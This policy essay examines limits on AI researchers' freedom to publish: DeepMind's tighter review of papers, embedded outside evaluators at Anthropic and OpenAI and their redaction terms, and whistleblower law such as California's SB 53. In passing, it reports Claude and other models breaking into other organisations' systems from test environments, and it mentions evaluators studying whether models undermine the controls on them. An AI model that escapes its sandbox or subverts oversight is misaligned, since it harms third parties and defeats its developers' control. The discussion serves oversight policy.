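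Google may just not have amended its large number of old contracts yet. But one employee told the Post that if the company cannot enforce the clause, its purpose is to intimidate people. British law already stops such clauses from blocking certain whistleblower reports, but Liguori wanted to tell the public that her employer was doing wrong, which is a much broader kind of speech. Even without a non-disparagement clause, a DeepMind researcher would still need the company's approval to publish a paper.

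### What DeepMind holds back

That approval has become harder to get. Seven current and former DeepMind researchers described tougher vetting to the Financial Times in April 2025, including the six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A person close to the company said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending time on work that DeepMind later refused to release for competitive reasons. The person added that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

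Google has reason to be cautious about publishing. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now. This is the most convincing form of the competitiveness objection. If a law obliged companies to publish their best methods, rivals would get years of expensive work for free, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next such project.

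The objection depends on what a paper contains. Some papers give rivals a method, such as a cheaper way to train a model, while others report a harm, such as a model's tendency to give bad medical advice. DeepMind's vetting apparently affected both kinds. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to release papers that revealed innovations competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's AI model, look bad beside other models. One current employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4.

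The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear that releasing it would look like a hostile act. If so, the company was not only protecting its own product. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely publishes them once the affected company has had a chance to fix the fault. These anonymous accounts cover a few papers and don't show how often DeepMind held back each kind.

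OpenAI's economic research is a cleaner test, because an estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy does not help a rival build a better model. OpenAI might lose some goodwill among customers and politicians by publishing one, and that would hurt its business. But the harm would come from people learning something about its technology, whereas publishing a method paper would give away the company's own invention.

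A delay also affects people differently depending on the kind of paper:

| Who | A method paper held for six months | A harm paper held for six months |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Keeps its lead over rivals | Avoids bad publicity, perhaps until after a launch |
| The author | May lose credit to someone who publishes first | May lose credit, and knows that the harm continues |
| Rivals | Have to find the method themselves | Do not know to look for the same fault in their own products |
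| Users | Lose little, though better products from rivals may arrive later | Keep using the product without knowing about the fault |

Suppose that 10,000 people a month tell the chatbot from Mara's company, after a hundred messages, that they want to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If the new version behaves like the old one, Mara's 11% figure implies that it would encourage 1,100 of them a month, or 6,600 over a six-month delay. If the company fixed the fault in the first week, the delay would do much less damage, although people who had already taken the advice would still not hear about the fault. A hold that ends when the company fixes the fault is therefore easier to defend than a fixed six-month hold.

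Many papers are hard to classify. Mara's employer could remove the training recipe from her paper and keep the 11% figure, which would address most of the competitive concern. Redaction is harder for Balesni's subject, because if a new design makes a model difficult to monitor, a full explanation of the danger may also reveal to rivals how the design works. A paper on how to break a model's safeguards can help attackers, which is a reason for delay unrelated to competition.

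The legal definition of a trade secret does not settle what should be cut from such papers. An undisclosed fault in a popular chatbot could count as a trade secret, since the company might lose customers if they found out. A company that applied the definition to its own papers could withhold almost any embarrassing result. The competitiveness objection therefore supports an exception for methods, preferably with someone outside the company checking the cuts, but it gives little support for withholding findings of harm.

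Disclosure also hurts a company more when its competitors don't have to disclose. DeepMind had reason to fear a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 while OpenAI did not have to publish GPT-4's faults. If a law required both companies to report harms, each would lose from its own reports but gain from the other's. Companies outside the law's reach would still have an advantage, though it is hard to say how large, because they would look safer than they are. They would not learn how to build anything from their competitors' reports of harm.

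### What scarce researchers can win

The best case for voluntary safeguards is that AI companies badly need their researchers. A company that treats them poorly may lose them to a competitor within weeks, along with much of what they know. Axios reported in October 2026 that researchers had used this bargaining power to change company policy. The disputes over contracts also suggest that researchers have this power. OpenAI gave up its exit terms soon after they became public, and Google has dropped the non-disparagement clause for new hires, although it is unclear how much the protests contributed to that.

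Researchers have particular leverage over publication rules because their careers depend on publishing. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and people with knowledge of the matter said the new vetting had contributed to some departures. A company that wants the best scientists has a selfish reason to let them publish. Staff also know which obstacles matter. Departing employees saw an exit agreement that forbade them to mention it, and a legislator drafting a bill would probably never have heard of it.

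OpenAI's staff have shown that they can influence the company when they act together. In November 2023 nearly all of them threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. The slogan they posted at the time, that OpenAI is nothing without its people, reappears at the end of the letter from Korbak and colleagues. But in 2023 almost everyone wanted the same thing, and many had money at stake because a sale of employees' shares was pending. A dispute over one paper, or over three dismissals whose details nobody can check, is unlikely to unite a company's staff like that.

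Pressure has also achieved less where companies had more to lose by giving way. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's military AI deal with the Pentagon, but the deal went ahead. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, had earlier taken a proposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They still had it when Google signed the deal. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but few employees can get a proposal to their chief executive, and his did not change the outcome.

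Google says it does not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who have left, so it gave up very little by dropping the clause for new hires. A finding that could delay a major launch is more like the Pentagon deal, because a lot of money is at stake. Researchers may therefore have less power in a dispute over a damaging paper than they appeared to have in the disputes over contract terms.

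### Researchers who are easier to replace

Suppose Mara's colleague Ines has found a way to cut the cost of training a model by a tenth. If Ines threatens to leave because the company has blocked her paper, the company has every reason to offer her something, since it risks losing her method to a competitor. If Mara threatens to leave over her paper on medical advice, the company risks losing the person who keeps finding faults in its chatbot. It may value her work, but it won't fear a rival hiring her. Ines therefore has more leverage than Mara, even though the company has better reason to hold back Ines's paper and users urgently need to know what Mara found.

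The departures at OpenAI suggest that this happens in practice. Economists who study AI's effects are skilled, but their work does not improve the next model, and there is no public sign that their leaving changed what the company publishes. Other employees have even less leverage. A junior researcher without well-known papers may not have another offer, and a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job may have little time to find a new one. If a reviewer objects to their wording, they will probably change it even when they disagree.

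Korbak, Wang and Balesni were not easy to replace. Two of them were lead authors on a paper about monitoring how models reason, written with people from across the industry, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their reputations will presumably help them find other work, but did not protect the jobs they had, and a new job will not give them back their access to OpenAI's models.

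Sought-after researchers can still protect their colleagues by winning a rule that covers everyone. When OpenAI released former employees from its non-disparagement terms, the change helped people who would never have risked their equity as Kokotajlo did. A rule guaranteeing publication after thirty days would help Mara in the same way, even if the company had adopted it to keep Ines. Case-by-case review would help Mara much less, because a manager could approve Ines's paper and ask Mara for one more study, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

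A union could give less sought-after staff some of this strength. Fortune reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid to unionise. They wanted to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, but a union could also negotiate a publication right for every researcher. Google could not then withdraw that right while the agreement was in force. The union would still need people like Ines to join a strike, since the company could probably manage for a while without people like Mara.

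Even a very strong researcher bargains for herself. She may agree to drop a troublesome paper in return for more pay or more computing power for her next project. Both she and the company would be content with that exchange, but the people who use the chatbot would have no say in it and would not find out that the paper had existed.

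## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

During 2026 several AI companies admitted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. The companies were trying to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's independence. METR, the non-profit that Tomek Korbak dealt with before OpenAI dismissed him in October, took part in most of these arrangements.

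METR started with much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* looks back on its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and asks readers not to call that work an audit. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, which had made no formal commitment to take those findings into account. By 2025, METR could publish a report on GPT-5, but OpenAI reviewed the text first. Sato, answering a question on METR's behalf, said the cuts were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

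### The terms of the 2026 pilot

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was assessing the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally, so it examined each company as a whole and did not wait for a product launch. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

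No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them this was a notice, not a request for permission. In response, it made small changes to correct details or add information.

The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves before the report was published, or have METR anonymize it. METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the release of any of its information.

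METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. That is reasonable, but a researcher with no access to lose might have published some of those claims with a caveat. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public get to see.

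### What a silent exit hides

Suppose ten companies join an assessment on these terms, and four have a serious problem, such as monitoring software that misses most of what it should catch. After each company reads its private report, three of those four leave, and nobody announces it. The public report covers the seven companies that stayed, one of which has the problem. The evaluator has written nothing false and no company has changed the text, but readers see a problem rate of about 14%, when the rate among the original ten was 40%.

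Companies in METR's pilot could read their private reports before deciding whether to stay, so a company could have left silently. No company is known to have done so, but that is weak evidence that none did, since the public would not see a silent exit. METR staff would probably not have answered a reporter who asked. In a February 2026 description of its confidentiality rules, METR warns staff that even confirming that they lack access to something can reveal information.

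One remedy is to publish the list of companies that start. In the invented case, readers would then know that ten companies started, seven finished and one of those had the problem, so between one and four of the ten had it. That range is wide, but it includes the true number, and the three companies that left would have to explain why. However, a public list would also cast unfair suspicion on companies that leave for harmless reasons, perhaps because their lawyers dislike a clause.

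Publishing the list might also discourage companies from joining. But a company that refuses at the outset hasn't seen its private report, so it can't base its refusal on the results. Some healthy companies would stay away and some troubled ones would join, which would distort the final figure less than departures by companies that already know they did badly. METR had reason to offer silent exits in its first attempt, because it had no template and needed all four companies to agree. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and by then the companies knew what they were joining.

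### Two pledges and an accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, regardless of what other companies did. Gyges (2026) reproduces the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

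A broader and vaguer promise followed on 29 September, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

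- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also treated self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms.

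The two chief executives had promised access like an employee's. The accord requires a company to have an outside evaluator, but the company could let that person visit only twice a year and read only documents it had selected. No regulator decides whether that is enough. OpenAI made both commitments within three weeks, and it could keep to the accord without giving evaluators the access promised.

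### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

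METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

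Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but bank examiners are there by law, and a bank cannot remove one for findings it dislikes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

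The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that can refuse that much money can probably resist pressure from a client. But Goodfire's main job here is to help OpenAI's researchers, which is different from telling the public whether OpenAI's models are safe.

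OpenAI gives each outside team the resources it thinks the evaluation needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. People who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on the company's devices, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information. The board's safety and security committee can read the full reports.

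Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them.

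| | METR's pilot at four companies, early 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Four assessors at OpenAI, November terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The most capable internal models, plus non-public information from each company | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Resources that OpenAI selects for each evaluation |
| Duration | One month | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
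| Who publishes | METR | METR | Each assessor, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but for Apollo Research not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator describe redactions? | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | Yes, and METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo Research can explain how they affect its conclusions |
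| Exit | A company could leave silently until it approved the release of its information | No law obliges Anthropic to keep its pledge of ongoing access | The pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce end on schedule, and any extension needs OpenAI's consent |

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's promise of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also says the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment, though he welcomes it because OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This looks to him like a retreat, but he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something fuller. He says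 former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI describes the agreements in more modest terms than Altman's pledge. It calls them a first phase and says the assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers. That is plausibly enough to satisfy the accord, as Mowshowitz accepts, but it is less than an employee gets. Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge or just not kept it yet depends on what it offers when these pilots end.

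The difference in access matters because outsiders may not know what to ask for, as Michael Wagner saw with visiting academics at Meta. An evaluator with an employee's access can browse and may find a document that nobody thought to mention. If OpenAI limits a team to the records for one evaluation, someone has to know in advance where the problem might be. METR can search OpenAI's largest training run freely, but its current assessment does not cover faults that appear only in smaller runs.

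A narrow task also has advantages. Transluce has only six weeks and might finish with little to report if it spent them exploring. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's rules also bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo Research can check the logs if it has access to them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI, which would then know that an employee had talked and might be able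 to guess which one.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer might be wrong and OpenAI would find it hard to disown a statement it had formally confirmed. But Korbak had been dismissed only weeks earlier, and an engineer who remembered that might avoid the subject at lunch.

These arrangements would do little for Mara and her paper on medical advice. If her company admitted a team to study whether its models sabotage their own controls, her finding would be outside the team's subject. A team with access as broad as METR's at Anthropic could at least look at her conversation logs and might decide to write about them. But the evaluators' right to publish would not let Mara publish her own paper. And a team that stays for six weeks would finish a week after the new version goes on sale.

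### Redaction in practice

On 5 November METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, which has already tested what readers can learn from such a report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

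The redaction terms were looser than the ones Anthropic had announced in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same assessment, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. An agreement described as "no veto" can let the company remove anything from a few customer names to most of the evidence.

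Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions but had to trust METR about much of the evidence behind them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns against relying on this kind of trust, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is young, she writes, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. In accounting, investors rarely see the invoices behind an audit, but they know the rules the auditor applied. Without such rules, two competent AI evaluators could read the same secret evidence and disagree, and an outsider could not tell which was right.

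METR's freedom to mention the redactions gave a politician something specific to ask for. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the full report from Anthropic. On 4 December the company declined, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up the work of other AI developers if it became public. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

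Anthropic's stated reason does not easily answer Byrne's argument, since a competitor learns nothing from a document that stays in a committee's safe. Anthropic could fairly ask who would read the copy and where the committee would keep it. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it, and Byrne needs the same agreement because his letter is only a request.

OpenAI's terms let the board's committee read the unredacted text, which the public cannot see. Directors have power over managers, so they can act on a finding, while a newspaper could only publish it. But directors also have a duty to the company, and they may be slow to tell the public about a fault that management has promised to fix.

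### Who depends on whom

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it lacks real independence, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The criticism of its independence draws on METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, in which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

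Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms, which address part of the criticism. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and METR can tell the public when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But disclosing friendships does not end them, and a law would have the same problem, because few people have the skills for this work and many of them know one another.

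Money is less of a weakness for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore could not bankrupt METR by ending their agreement, but it could take away METR's access. A reader commented below METR's summary of the spring pilot that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in March, but since the September pledges, a company that dismissed its evaluators would have to explain why it had abandoned a public promise made a few months earlier.

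Anthropic could not quietly expel six people whose arrival it had announced to the press, but a gradual reduction in their access would be harder to report. If managers stopped inviting METR to certain meetings, or staff took longer to answer its questions, METR would have to decide whether each small change was worth a public dispute with the company it still needed to study.

A company can also choose among evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. It also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt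 AI, so it could lose work if a report frightened them. That gives it a reason to go easy on Anthropic that METR lacks, though it may not act on it.

Several evaluators make a problem harder to hide if they examine the same thing. OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different subject, so nobody is well placed to notice what one of them missed. When the agreements expire, OpenAI can choose which ones to renew. Legislators could limit that choice by having the state designate the assessors, as under California's SB 813.

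### The security objection

Opponents of outside access argue that the more people see how a company builds and guards its AI, the more likely that information is to reach an attacker. Anthropic makes a version of this argument to explain why it uses evaluators. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

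Attackers can get information from an evaluator's published report or by stealing it from the evaluator. Redaction reduces the first risk fairly well, because an evaluator can report that a monitoring system has a serious gap without explaining how to exploit it. OpenAI's protocols also include responsible disclosure periods. In computer security, this usually means that whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and waits for a fix before publishing. Together, redaction and disclosure periods cover most of what an attacker could learn from a report.

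They do not protect against theft. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either case. It described both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

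The March theft is weak evidence for the objection, because the stolen key gave access only to models the public could already use. The May attempt is stronger evidence, because the attackers were after internal data and METR had left the entry point open by mistake. METR will also attract more capable attackers as it holds more secrets.

METR already had detailed confidentiality rules by then. Its February description sets out six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff can reach most systems only from approved devices, and METR keeps a log of mistakes. These rules did not stop METR from exposing the entry point three months later, but they should mean that someone who broke into one project would find little about the others.

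The autumn agreements protect secrets better because source code and training records can stay on the company's machines. METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's laptops, and OpenAI requires assessors to handle sensitive material in OpenAI's offices. A thief who got into an evaluator's network should therefore find much less, even though embedded evaluators can see more than earlier ones did. An evaluator could still be careless or take a bribe, but so could an employee, and six more people add little to the risk a large company already runs with its own staff.

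Keeping outsiders away also creates security risks. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. These incidents show that the companies had overlooked weaknesses in their own test environments, which outsiders might have caught. They do not show that the companies are worse than METR at keeping secrets, since the models were breaking into other people's systems and nobody was stealing the companies' files.

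The confidentiality rules that let companies safely admit evaluators also limit what evaluators can say. METR tells its staff to base any comment on AI companies strictly on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a particular element, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company can yet do a certain task. Such a statement from someone who has tested several companies' unreleased models would reveal something about those models. As a result, some of the people with the best view of the whole industry cannot speak freely about it, even in a private conversation with a legislator.

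The security objection does not clearly favour voluntary agreements over law. If six evaluators can work safely at Anthropic at the company's invitation, the same people using the same laptops would pose no greater risk if a statute required their presence. A company that chooses its own evaluators can turn away a group with poor security, so a legal scheme would have to set a security standard for evaluators. A badly drafted law could also weaken security, for instance by ordering every company to send its unredacted files to one government office, where a single break-in would expose them all.

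## Whistleblower law and a right to publish

Legislators have so far protected AI researchers mainly through whistleblower law, which bars employers from retaliating against people who report danger or wrongdoing. These protected disclosures usually have to go to an authority or to someone inside the company who can deal with the problem. A statutory right to publish would also cover ordinary findings, which researchers could release to anyone without accusing the company of anything.

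Suppose Mara, the psychologist in the earlier examples, studies a homework tutor that her company sells to schools. Pupils who use it for a term finish their assignments a third faster than pupils who work alone, but they score six points lower in an exam they sit without it. The company does not want this published. The tutor puts nobody in danger and selling it is not a crime, so Mara has no wrongdoing to report. If she sent the study to a regulator anyway, the law probably would not protect her job, and the regulator would have no reason to act. Head teachers choosing a tutor could use the result, but they will see it only if she can publish it.

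### The "Right to Warn" letter

In "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the June 2024 open letter about confidentiality agreements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the signatories also complained about the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal yet.

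The letter asked AI companies, rather than legislatures, for four commitments. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

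The last commitment goes further than the California law and the main Senate bill that came later, neither of which protects public disclosure. But all four commitments concern risks, so a company that kept them all could still refuse to release Mara's study of the homework tutor.

### Who can use California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its employee protections cover risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

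The new protections apply only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. A researcher who tests whether models can help build weapons should qualify, but Mara, who studies how chatbots affect their users, probably does not.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high bar for that term:

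- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
- The harm must come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

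Mara's finding about prescribed medicines would fall well short of the law's standard. In that example, the chatbot encourages 1,100 people a month to stop taking a medicine. If one in twenty came to serious harm, that would be 55 people, which is above the law's figure. But these would be 55 separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control.

The other ground for a report is a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about those risks. A researcher who finds that her company skipped a test required by its plan can therefore report this without showing that anyone is in danger. This second ground makes the law somewhat broader than Sayidali and colleagues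 suggest when they write that it protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect reports to journalists, academics or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contacts with METR, an outside evaluator. Those contacts would seem to fall outside this protection even if they had concerned a catastrophic risk.

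### What SB 53 does for those it covers

Large developers must give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share each report and its response with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in that report. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

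The remedies are the strongest part of the law. A company may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making one of these reports. If it punishes her, she need only show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for a court order early in the case, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter her colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order, so it could spare her a long wait out of work while the case goes on.

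Companies rarely admit to retaliation, so it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 could make a company prove its reason in court, but only if the employee had reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Concerns about child safety are unlikely to be either.

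A report under SB 53 also stays largely secret, because the law exempts it from California's rules on public records. The attorney general may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of such reports. Secrecy protects the employee and can keep a dangerous method from people who would misuse it. But it also keeps scientists outside government from seeing the finding, so they cannot check it or build on it.

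The legislature noted in the bill's opening findings that companies do internal research on their technologies' impacts, and that public trust would benefit from more information about what the most advanced AI can do. The bill required the companies to publish certain documents but gave their researchers no right to publish.

### The criticism that late changes narrowed it

The state Assembly made major amendments to the bill on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it, according to *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate analysis from the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who could use the protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

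The final definition of a covered employee supports the complaint about eligibility. It excludes contractors, although AI companies rely on them for safety testing, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* points out. It also excludes employees whose jobs don't involve addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can still use California's older whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53 or another law, but they have no new protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. A data-centre engineer who happens to find signs that a model could escape its developer's control would be in that position.

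Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law but praises its secure channel, its protection for internal reports and the duty to tell employees about their rights. That duty is useful because an employee who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may well assume that it forbids her to contact the attorney general.

Anthropic backed an earlier version of the bill, along with civil society, labour and AI safety groups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed that version, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

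### The federal bills

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The year before, he had written to Sam Altman about allegations that OpenAI used illegally restrictive confidentiality agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

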